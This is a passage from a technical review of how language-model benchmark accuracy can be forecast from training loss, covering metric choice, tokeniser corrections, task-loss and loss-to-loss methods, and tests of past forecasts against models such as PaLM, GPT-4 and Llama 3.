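Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most reported jumps arise this way. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens, they write accuracy as roughly $e^{-\ell L}$, where $L$ is the loss per answer token. Gadre and colleagues point out that this is their own exponential with $\epsilon = k = 1$ and $\gamma = \ell$. So there is a reason to use the exponential on tasks with exact answers, but $L$ is then the task loss, not the loss on general text.

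Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument by asking four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct the answer. Under the formula, this distance is about $\ell(1-p)$, which contains no high power of $p$, and the scores improved smoothly with model size.

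They also generated more test questions, because a small test cannot measure a very low score. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% averages half a correct answer on a 500-question test. With the larger tests, every model scored above zero, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. The independence assumption is false, as they acknowledge, because a model that knows how to add will tend to get all the digits right together.

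The pattern extends beyond arithmetic. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed by hand on BIG-bench appeared under just two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other, a multiple-choice metric, gives credit only when the model assigns the right option the highest probability. On tasks where the scores of Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump under the multiple-choice metric, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

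### Wrong options on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice scores have a different problem, since the answer can be a single letter and there is no long string to get right. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of these scores step by step for five model families on twelve benchmarks:

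1. Take the log probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write next.
2. Turn this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options.
4. Give one point if the correct option has the largest share, and none otherwise.

The third step depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.4, which is a loss of 0.92 nats. At that same loss, the model is scored as right if the other three options get 0.2 each, but as wrong if one of them gets the whole 0.6.

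For each question, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step but for only 40% after the third, and the share was lower still for accuracy. The Brier score barely helped, because it also depends on the wrong options.

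Models with more compute usually give more probability to both the correct option and the wrong ones, perhaps because they get better at recognising what a plausible answer looks like. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends.

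They also argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out when a forecaster averages over questions. They are right in that the average probability on the correct option does not determine average accuracy, but average accuracy can still change smoothly as the loss falls. In the OPT checkpoints, the average over 74 BIG-bench tasks followed perplexity closely, even though single tasks fluctuated. These results are good reason to distrust curves for single questions, and some reason to distrust curves for single multiple-choice benchmarks.

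### What smoother metrics repair

A smoother metric can show progress that accuracy misses. If edit distance on arithmetic improves steadily while accuracy stays near zero, a forecaster knows that accuracy will eventually rise and can use the power of $p$ to estimate when. Wei accepts in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that some tasks that look emergent under exact match improve smoothly under another metric.

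People who use a model for arithmetic still want the exact sum, however, so a forecast of a smooth metric such as edit distance has to be converted to accuracy using the same steep curve. If a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per digit and the true figure is 90%, the predicted score on ten-digit answers is about 60% and the actual score is about 35%. On multiple-choice tests, the conversion also requires the probabilities of the wrong options, which the smooth metric may leave out.

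Some jumps remain under continuous metrics, such as the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition from different random starting points fell into separate clusters, even when measured by the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which is a continuous metric. A developer who trains one model of each size could therefore see a jump, or miss one, partly by luck. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models during single training runs.

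### When extrapolation is justified

A forecaster needs models that already score above chance. Gadre and colleagues therefore kept only the 17 of their 46 tasks on which at least one model of 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, reversed direction, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Lines, sigmoids and exponentials only rise or only fall, so none of them can describe a reversal.

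The shape can also change with the experimental set-up. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, reversed direction in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in another team's experiments, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. The second team's scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho attribute this to the models' losses being too close together, since a trend did appear in Gadre and colleagues' data, which covered a wider range of losses.

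The ceiling should be estimated separately from the fit, for instance by auditing the answer key. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once a curve passes a third of its ceiling. They would trust it only when independent evidence establishes the ceiling, and perhaps only if the curve is also known to be symmetric.

Fitting the curve also requires many points past the first rise, ideally past the bend. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, simulated a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1 and a little noise. The software found no fit with 16 points from the lower part of the curve, or with points running up to the midpoint. When the points extended to 88% of the ceiling, the fitted ceilings still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. At 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Cook recommends a few points spread along the whole curve rather than many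 at one end.

The GPT-3 scores behind the 2020 forecast were mostly above chance, but Finnveden guessed several of the ceilings and had few data points past any bend in the curve. Scores like these can support a forecast for about ten times the compute, where the candidate curves give nearly the same predictions. At a thousand times the compute, where Finnveden placed the earliest near-optimal scores, the forecast depends largely on the choice of curve.

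## Which loss should be measured, and on what text?

Before comparing losses from two laboratories, a forecaster has to correct for differences between their tokenisers and check that both laboratories used the same test text.

### From nats per token to bits per byte

A tokeniser that packs more text into each token makes every prediction harder, which raises the loss per token. Dividing the loss by the amount of text removes this effect:

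$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

The $\ln 2$ converts nats to bits. An ordinary English character takes one byte, while characters in many other scripts take two or more. Converting loss per token to bits per byte works because the token losses in a passage add up to the whole passage's negative log probability, which depends very little on how the tokeniser splits the text.

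When Meta changed its tokeniser between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the average length of a token in English text rose from 3.17 to 3.94 characters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The table shows how this affects the loss of a model that predicts English equally well with either tokeniser. The starting loss of 1.80 is invented.

| | Llama 2 tokeniser | Llama 3 tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per token | 3.17 | 3.94 |
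| Loss, nats per token | 1.80 | 2.24 |
| Perplexity | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Bits per byte | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The loss rises by 0.44 nats although the model is no worse. That is about 17 times the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

Finnveden ran into the same problem in 2022, in the comments on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*. Finnveden was surprised that Chinchilla's irreducible loss was as high as 1.69, having seen estimates of about 0.7 for ideal text prediction. Another commenter pointed out that the two figures were in different units and calculated that a token was roughly 4.3 characters. At that rate, 1.69 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per byte, which is lower than 0.7.

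Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenisers, but it still depends on the test text. DeepMind reported Chinchilla's bits per byte on many collections of documents, and the figures vary widely. Choosing the test text therefore means judging which abilities matter, and researchers disagree, for example, about whether code is a good choice.

### Converting Kaplan's loss to Chinchilla's

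Kaplan et al. and DeepMind used different tokenisers and different text, and only DeepMind's Chinchilla law includes an irreducible loss. Measuring loss in bits per byte could correct only for the difference in tokenisers, and DeepMind published no scaling law in that unit.

In a 2023 update to the forecast, Finnveden got around this by converting through parameters and tokens, which mean nearly the same thing in both studies:

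1. Take the loss that OpenAI published for each GPT-3 model.
2. Use Kaplan's formulas to find the minimum parameters and tokens needed to reach that loss.
3. Put those two numbers into the published Chinchilla law and keep only the reducible loss.

A simpler method is to put each model's actual parameter and token counts into the Chinchilla law, as Finnveden did for PaLM. But Finnveden expected this to underestimate the loss of the small GPT-3 models, because it assumes that they benefited fully from their 300 billion tokens, and OpenAI had probably not tuned their training well enough for that.

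To compare the two methods, Finnveden worked out how much compute a compute-optimal model would need to match each GPT-3 model. The methods agree at around $3\times10^{21}$ operations but differ by a factor of about 4 for the smallest models and about 1.6 for GPT-3 itself. With the published exponents, the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.15}$, so a factor of 4 in compute changes it by about a fifth and a factor of 1.6 by about 7%.

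The conversion assumes that Kaplan's formula was accurate for models trained OpenAI's way. It also assumes that OpenAI and DeepMind were about equally good at training models when they divided compute as Kaplan recommended. The second assumption is weakest for the smallest models, because later work traced much of Kaplan's error to how small models were trained.

The published Chinchilla constants are another source of error, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that these constants fit DeepMind's own data poorly. By the simpler method, the smallest GPT-3 model has 3.1 times the reducible loss of the largest with the published constants and 4.5 times with the refitted ones. The choice of constants stretches or compresses the horizontal axis, so a curve fitted with one set can't be used with losses calculated from the other.

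### Task loss and the two-step forecast

A forecaster can avoid choosing a general test text by using task loss, the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, usually adjusted for their length. The forecaster first predicts task loss from compute (or from model size and training data), then predicts accuracy from task loss.

Meta used this method to forecast the largest Llama 3 model before training it. It trained small models of several sizes at each compute budget, with budgets ranging from $6\times10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ operations. For each budget, Meta fitted a parabola to the validation losses and took the model size at its minimum as compute-optimal. Extending the trend to $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

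To forecast the score, Meta fitted a straight line to the compute-optimal models' task loss against the logarithm of compute, then a sigmoid from task loss to accuracy:

$$L_{\text{task}} = u - v\ln C, \qquad a = b + \frac{h}{1+e^{k(L_{\text{task}}-L_0)}}$$

Here $a$ is raw accuracy, $b$ is the floor, $b+h$ is the ceiling, $L_0$ is the task loss at the midpoint and $k$ sets the steepness. With the small models alone, Meta would have had to guess the upper part of the sigmoid, so it added the Llama 2 models to the second fit. These had a different tokeniser and mix of training text, so Meta was assuming that neither changes how task loss translates into accuracy.

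On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast slightly underestimated the final model's score. This is impressive at 3,800 times the compute of the largest of the small runs, but it is only one benchmark. The straight line also has no lower bound, so it would eventually predict a negative task loss.

Meta's first step works only for compute-optimal models, and most developers now overtrain. In 2024 Akshita Bhagia and others addressed this with a "model ladder", a set of small models that vary in both size and amount of training text. Their first step is the Chinchilla law with its constants refitted to task loss, and their second is again a sigmoid. They forecast the scores of two overtrained models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Training the ladder took 1% of the compute used for the two models combined.

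| | Llama 3 | Model ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, parameters | 40 million to 16 billion | 190 million to 1.3 billion |
| Small models, training text | Compute-optimal models selected | 1 to 10 times the compute-optimal amount |
| Target | 405 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters with 4 trillion tokens; 13 billion with 5 trillion |
| Target's compute, relative to the largest small run | 3,800 times | About 80 and 190 times |
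| Error | Slightly too low on ARC Challenge | Within 2 points on four benchmarks, 6.9 points on average on the other four |

The two targets had about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, well beyond the ladder's maximum of about 200, so the forecast extrapolated the degree of overtraining as well as the compute. Even so, an error of 6.9 points is large for comparing two models.

### Is a separate fit for each benchmark worth it?

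The main advantage of task loss is that it measures the model on the material it will be tested on. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training text shifts the relation between general loss and task loss. A forecaster who fits accuracy to task loss doesn't depend on that relation. But task loss doesn't account for the probabilities of the wrong options, so two models with the same task loss can get different scores.

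Task loss also seems to help on tasks where the model writes out a solution. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations* (2025) compares three ways to forecast the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The constants were stable over about the last five orders of magnitude of compute when the fit used the likelihood of reference solutions, but over only the last 1.5 to 2.5 when it used compute, or parameters and tokens. Stable constants make the forecast less sensitive to the choice of small models, though they don't guarantee that it is accurate.

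Task loss requires a separate fit for every benchmark. The ladder formulas have five constants in the first step and four in the second, so eight benchmarks need 72 constants. With general loss, all eight can share the first step, which reduces the total to 37. Each task loss also comes from a limited number of questions, so it is noisier than a loss averaged over millions of tokens. A forecaster can't calculate task loss for a benchmark that doesn't exist yet or has no written answers.

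Task loss is worth the extra work for forecasting one existing benchmark, because a curve based on general loss often fails on single tasks. General loss is simpler and may be good enough for forecasting an average over many benchmarks if the training text stays the same.

### Carrying a fit from one dataset to another

A developer who changes the training text would normally have to train a new set of small models. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a way to reuse most of the old ones. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, which ranged from web pages to pure code, and paired models that had the same size and number of training tokens. If $L_0$ is the loss of a model trained and measured on the old dataset, and $L_1$ is the loss of its partner on the new one, then

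$$L_1 \approx K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_1$$

where $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the irreducible losses, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. This is the shifted power law that Mayilvahanan and colleagues later used for task loss.

Suppose $E_0 = 1.8$, $E_1 = 1.2$, $K = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 0.9$. A model with a loss of 2.8 on the old dataset has a reducible loss of 1.0, so its partner should have a loss of $0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0$ on the new one. If a larger model has a loss of 2.3 on the old dataset, its partner should have a loss of about 1.63 on the new one.

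The same formula can translate a whole scaling law, but only if the law keeps its form when its reducible part is raised to a power. The Chinchilla law doesn't, because a power of a sum of two penalties is not itself a sum of two such penalties. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore added an irreducible loss to the Kaplan law:

$$L = E + (x + y)^{\beta}$$

Here $x = (A/N)^{\alpha/\beta}$ depends on size and $y = B/D$ on data. Raising the reducible part to the power $\kappa$ multiplies the outer exponent by $\kappa$. The law for the new dataset therefore has $\alpha$ and $\beta$ multiplied by $\kappa$, $A$ by $K^{1/(\kappa\alpha)}$ and $B$ by $K^{1/(\kappa\beta)}$, where both factors use the old exponents.

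Across the six datasets, $\kappa$ stayed between 0.88 and 1.13, while $K$ ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. So the datasets differed more in the size of the penalties than in how quickly the penalties shrank. The translation also implies that the compute-optimal model size is the same for every dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this a strong conclusion and warn that, although it roughly held for their six datasets, it may fail for others.

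The translated law, fitted using 88 models trained on the old dataset and only eight trained on the new one, explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variance in loss among all 88 models trained on the new dataset. A law fitted to all 88 of those models explained 98.7% to 99.2%, and a law fitted to the eight alone explained between 45% and 97.5%, depending on the dataset.

That test stayed within the range of the small models. In a harder test, Brandfonbrener and colleagues forecast the task loss of a model with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the compute of the largest small run. The forecaster has already trained a model of this size on the old dataset, but only eight small models on the new one. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true task loss.

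| Method | HellaSwag | ARC Easy | MMLU, humanities | MMLU, science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the old models' training loss | 1.6% | 10.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| From the old models' task loss | 1.2% | 17.6% | 23.1% | 6.4% |
| From compute, new models only | 1.7% | 14.3% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Scaling law, new models only | 2.1% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Assume the new dataset changes nothing | 9.2% | 24.8% | 11.0% | 11.5% |

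Forecasting from the old models' training loss gave the lowest error on two tests and close to the lowest on the others. Forecasting from their task loss did badly on the MMLU humanities questions, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute to noise. Errors in task loss also carry over into the accuracy forecast, and the 10% error on ARC Easy is too large for that forecast to be precise.

The method depends on the irreducible losses, which are hard to estimate, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect errors in these estimates to cause most failures beyond 20 times the compute. Their curves also give a reason to measure loss on text close to the task. As models trained on web text with little code improved on that text, their loss on code fell less and less, and its curve levelled off well above the loss that training on code could achieve.

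### Replacing the single average

All these methods reduce a model's predictions on a text to one average. Three groups published alternatives in 2026, each keeping different information that the average discards.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the losses on individual tokens separate. The researchers trained a small neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its accuracy so far and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 tokens. They trained the network on 144 public training runs, then gave it the first 20% of new runs and had it predict accuracy for the rest.

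Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid fitted to average loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoid the true future loss. The network also picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoid.

Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of this gain to the flexible network and the accuracy history, which leaves roughly 0.16 points for the token losses. Replacing the token losses with the average loss worked no better than giving the network no loss at all. The method needs accuracy scores from a run that has already started, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but can't forecast a model's scores before training.

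Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, kept the loss on each kind of text separate. They measured it on more than 200 validation sets and fitted the accuracy on each benchmark as

$$a = c + \frac{h}{1+\exp(k_1L_1 + k_2L_2 + \cdots + k_nL_n + m)}$$

where $L_1$ to $L_n$ are the losses on the different sets and the weights $k_1$ to $k_n$ depend on the benchmark. In the earlier example of two models with the same average loss on code and fiction, a programming test could put most of its weight on code and so tell the models apart. This is a direct answer to the problem that changing the training text shifts the curve.

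Li and colleagues used the formula to choose a mixture of training text for a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active at a time. A second formula predicted each benchmark's weighted sum of losses from the mixture and the model size. They fitted it to models with up to 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active. Their mixture gave a weighted average score of 53.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for the best mixture from an earlier scaling law and 49.6% for the best one designed by hand. They report that the search took less than half the compute of earlier methods.

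The gain over the earlier law is only 0.6 points, and it reflects the whole procedure, including a new formula for mixtures and a better choice of small runs, so it doesn't show how much the separate losses contributed. With over 200 weights per benchmark, overfitting is also a risk. Li and colleagues get enough data points by using many checkpoints from each run, but checkpoints from the same run resemble one another. Their formula did predict scores accurately on held-out data.

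Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) changed both the text and the measure in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They took solutions to hard problems, generated by strong models, and recorded how a candidate model predicted each token. Besides the loss, they recorded measures such as whether the solution's next token was among the model's top five guesses and how uncertain the model was at that point. They combined 10 measures with 8 ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 metrics. A model can do well on these metrics before it can solve any of the problems.

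They tested how well the metrics ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks in competition mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. In each trial, they chose or fitted the metrics on four benchmarks and tested them on the other two.

| Predictor | Average rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single metric | 0.54 |
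| Combination of three metrics | 0.78 |
| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering. The low figure for general loss may be partly due to tokenisation, since models from different families often use different tokenisers. If Patel and colleagues calculated the loss per token without correcting for this, the baseline was weaker than it needed to be. These models had also been post-trained, which can change reasoning scores far more than it changes how well the models predict web pages.

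Forecasting a score is harder than ranking finished models. Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. Over ten benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 points with the new metrics, 5.9 with general loss and 5.5 with compute. General loss was still more accurate on three of the ten, including ARC Easy, where its error was 0.1 points and the new metric's was 4.9.

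These ten benchmarks were easier multiple-choice tests. On the six hard benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the metrics to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each metric's range. They did not forecast accuracy on those six, or test whether the trends continue from small models to larger ones.

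## How accurate have forecasts from loss been?

Finnveden checked the 2020 forecast against three later models (Google's PaLM and PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-4). Each model's average score was close to the curve fitted to earlier models. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because Finnveden had to estimate the models' losses. Other researchers have run stronger tests by training a series of models themselves, fitting curves to the small ones and comparing the predictions with the large ones' results.

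### PaLM, PaLM 2 and GPT-4

PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden added PaLM's few-shot scores to the old graph without refitting the sigmoids, which had been fitted only to the eight GPT-3 models. PaLM's average score was on the curve. Its SuperGLUE score was above the curve for that benchmark, and its scores on common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on theirs. Its scores were below the curves for sentence completion, factual questions and the Winograd tests, which ask what a pronoun refers to. PaLM did much better than GPT-3 on ANLI, where GPT-3 had barely beaten guessing.

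Finnveden's 2023 update added PaLM 2 and GPT-4 and refitted the curves to include PaLM. PaLM 2 showed about the same pattern across categories as PaLM. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the curve on ARC Challenge, matched it on HellaSwag, and fell short on WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution, and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic.

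| | PaLM | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, operations | $2.5\times10^{24}$ | $7.3\times10^{24}$, from leaked figures | $2\times10^{25}$, an outside estimate |
| Compute relative to GPT-3 | 8 times | 23 times | 64 times |
| Models behind the curves | GPT-3 family | GPT-3 family and PaLM | GPT-3 family and PaLM |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Several | One | Several |
| Average score | On the curve | Close to the curve | On the curve |

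Google did not report PaLM's loss, so Finnveden calculated it from the model's size and training text using the Kaplan law, which gives about 1.52 nats. GPT-3's position on the graph came from its measured loss, which was slightly higher than the law predicts. PaLM's scores were better than the trend if its true loss was also higher than predicted, but worse than the trend if Google's improved training methods brought its loss below 1.52. Finnveden leaned towards the second possibility because he had expected methods to improve somewhat in the two years after GPT-3.

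PaLM also resembles GPT-3 too closely to test the most important assumption, that benchmark scores depend only on a model's loss and not on how the model reached it. PaLM was trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter and GPT-3 on 1.7. PaLM 2 would be a better test, because the leaked figures (340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens) imply about 11 tokens per parameter. But Finnveden could only place it between $3.9\times10^{24}$ and $1.4\times10^{25}$ operations of compute-optimal training. Its average score is slightly above the curve at the low end of that range and slightly below it at the high end.

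For GPT-4, Finnveden used Epoch AI's compute estimate and assumed that OpenAI had used that compute as efficiently as the Chinchilla scaling law allows. Better methods and fine-tuning should then have put GPT-4 above the curve, so Finnveden considered its on-trend average perhaps slightly disappointing. Scores on the four benchmarks were also close to the maximum, where most reasonable curves give similar forecasts and a forecast of 95% can't be more than five points too low.

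These checks support the curve from loss to average score, over a range of compute in which several different curves would have predicted the scores about as well. They do not test the 2020 cost estimates, because the 2023 update replaced the Kaplan law with the Chinchilla law, which predicts faster progress for the same compute even without data from new models.

### Holding back the largest models

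A forecaster can run more tests with existing models by fitting a curve to all but the best ones and measuring its error on those. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this with 36 models from 11 families, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. It estimated each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then fitted a sigmoid from loss to score on BIG-bench and MMLU. Its predictions of the overall score across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points.

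Individual BIG-bench tasks were harder to predict. Epoch AI's error was below 10% on more than half of them but much larger on a minority, especially tasks with multiple-choice scoring. The fits also required some models that had already made progress on the task. The losses were again estimates, and the models came from developers who used different training text, so the 6-point error has several sources. It is a fair guide to the accuracy an outsider can achieve using published information.

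Gadre and colleagues removed most of these complications. They trained all 104 of their models themselves, on three collections of web text (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), and measured every loss on the same held-out part of C4. To forecast a large model they used only a handful of small ones:

1. They fitted the loss law to five models, with 11 to 411 million parameters. Four had trained on 20 tokens per parameter and one on 320.
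2. They added a model with 1.4 billion parameters and fitted their exponential curve from loss to the average error rate on 17 tasks.
3. They projected the loss of each target model and read its error rate off the curve.

The targets were the compute-optimal model with 6.9 billion parameters and the heavily overtrained one with 1.4 billion. For the RedPajama versions, the projected losses were within 0.7% of the true ones, although each target used over 200 times the compute of all five small models together. The forecast of the average error rate missed by 0.05% for the larger model and 3.6% for the overtrained one. Each target used over 20 times the compute of the models used for this forecast.

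These are percentages of the actual error rate, so forecasting an error rate of 40% when it is really 50% is a miss of 20%. The table shows the misses for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, including those on four tasks that Gadre and colleagues forecast separately.

| Training text | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
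| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

The 0.05% miss on RedPajama must be partly luck, since the same method missed by 2.9% on RefinedWeb. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the second step, the RedPajama miss rises to 10.6%, which would be about four percentage points if the true error rate were 40%. Leaving out that model also lengthens the extrapolation, because the target then has about 280 times the compute of the largest model used to fit the curve, up from 24 times. The curve from loss to score therefore needs larger models and more compute than the loss law does. Gadre and colleagues used about 1,000 GPU-hours for the curve and 100 for the loss law.

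Forecasting was also easier because small models could already beat chance on all 17 tasks. A forecaster could select tasks this way in advance, but doing so excludes hard tests such as MMLU, which Gadre and colleagues left to later work. They also found that the loss law became unreliable for models trained on only five tokens per parameter, and often for models trained on C4 and tested on code.

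### Why averages are easier to forecast

Some of the error on a single task is specific to that task, such as an odd set of questions or a jump at an unusual loss. When one task comes out above its curve and another below, the errors partly cancel. If the error on each of $n$ tasks has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors on any two tasks have correlation $\rho$, then the error of the average has standard deviation

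$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging over 17 tasks reduces an error of 10 points per task to 2.4 if the errors are independent, but only to 5 if they have a correlation of 0.2. A wrong projection of the loss shifts the forecast for every task in the same direction, so averaging over more tasks does not remove the resulting error.

Averaging also smooths the curve enough for a simple function to fit it, because the tasks whose scores jump do so at different losses. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes the same contrast between average and individual results in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which used compute rather than loss. OpenAI extrapolated the average result on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with a thousandth of the compute, but noted that results on individual problems could get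 worse with scale.

An accurate forecast of an average score is less useful to someone who cares about a particular ability. For example, a developer worried about one dangerous skill learns little from a correct forecast of the average score on 17 mostly easy tests.

### The case that scores are unpredictable

The most serious criticism is based on the same models. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 39% of the 46 tasks improve predictably as the loss falls. They transformed the loss so that the exponential becomes a straight line, plotted each task's scores against it, and counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed the line closely.

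They also showed that the choice of validation text can change which training text looks better. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama follow the same curve when loss is measured on C4. When loss is measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seem much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looks better when loss is measured on C4, and C4 looks better when it is measured on the code.

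This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 contains little. A RedPajama model can reach a low loss on code while being poor at ordinary English, so it scores worse than a C4 model with the same code loss. Both comparisons use the same models and scores, and only the loss on the horizontal axis differs. This is a problem when comparing training datasets, but less of one when predicting the scores of a larger model trained on the same text.

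The third part of the criticism concerns the test procedure. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results on ten tasks used by both Gadre and colleagues and another project, which had released checkpoints of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. They computed the loss of 200 of these checkpoints on C4 so that they could plot scores from both projects against the same measure of loss. On three tasks, the scores clearly followed different trends in the two projects. MMLU scores, for example, rose in both, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed.

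The projects used different architectures, prompts and numbers of solved examples. Gadre and colleagues used a version of one social reasoning test that had wrong answers in its key, so Lourie, Hu and Cho left it out of the analysis. A curve based on scores from one laboratory's test software can give wrong predictions for another's, even when the benchmark has the same name.

### How far the criticism reaches

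The 39% comes from 46 particular tasks and mostly small models, and it is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. Small models that can't do a task produce a flat or noisy plot, but a clear trend may appear once larger models begin to succeed. Some of the failures are also specific to fitting a straight line. Lourie, Hu and Cho say a sigmoid better suits tasks whose scores stay flat and then jump, so a forecaster with points on both sides of the jump might still predict those scores. They acknowledge that the two projects may share biases and that better techniques may overcome the problems.

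The criticism also doesn't affect the result for averages, since Gadre and colleagues forecast a 17-task average from the same experiments. Both papers show that single tasks are hard to forecast, and they differ mainly in their criteria for success. The 39% figure is the more useful warning for someone choosing which benchmark to forecast.

One reply, from *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, is to skip the loss and fit accuracy directly to compute. Another is to make the tests easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of the solution to each problem, or let a stronger model influence their choice of words. Small models that scored near zero on the original test then began to score points. For models with compute $C$ and an amount of help $H$, they fitted a sigmoid whose simplest form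 is

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1\log_{10}C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)}}$$

The full version adds a floor and adjustable limits. In this formula, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, so the small models' results with help show how larger models will do without it. Setting $H=0$ gives the forecast.

This method used models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. Its prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three hard benchmarks, the method's median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. Those curves used compute or model size rather than loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much hints would improve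 a forecast from loss. But the method addresses the worst case for a loss-to-accuracy curve, when every existing model still fails the test.

Two of the critics, Lourie and Cho, have since taken a more favourable view of loss for a narrower purpose. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues argue that a researcher who only wants to improve a model can rely on loss as long as the training data stays fixed. A design that needs less compute to reach every loss also needs less to reach every ability, even if nobody can predict the loss at which an ability will appear.

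### Errors in the projected loss

A two-step forecast can go wrong in either step. The first step, predicting the loss, has a good record in purpose-built experiments. Delphi is a series of open models from the Marin project. Its developers published a forecast before the largest run, which used $10^{23}$ operations. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast, based on models trained with less than 1/300 of that compute, was within 0.2% of the final loss.

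Accuracy depends heavily on how the forecaster fits the scaling law. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on seven large Delphi runs. The developers' forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla law fitted to 81 smaller runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much.

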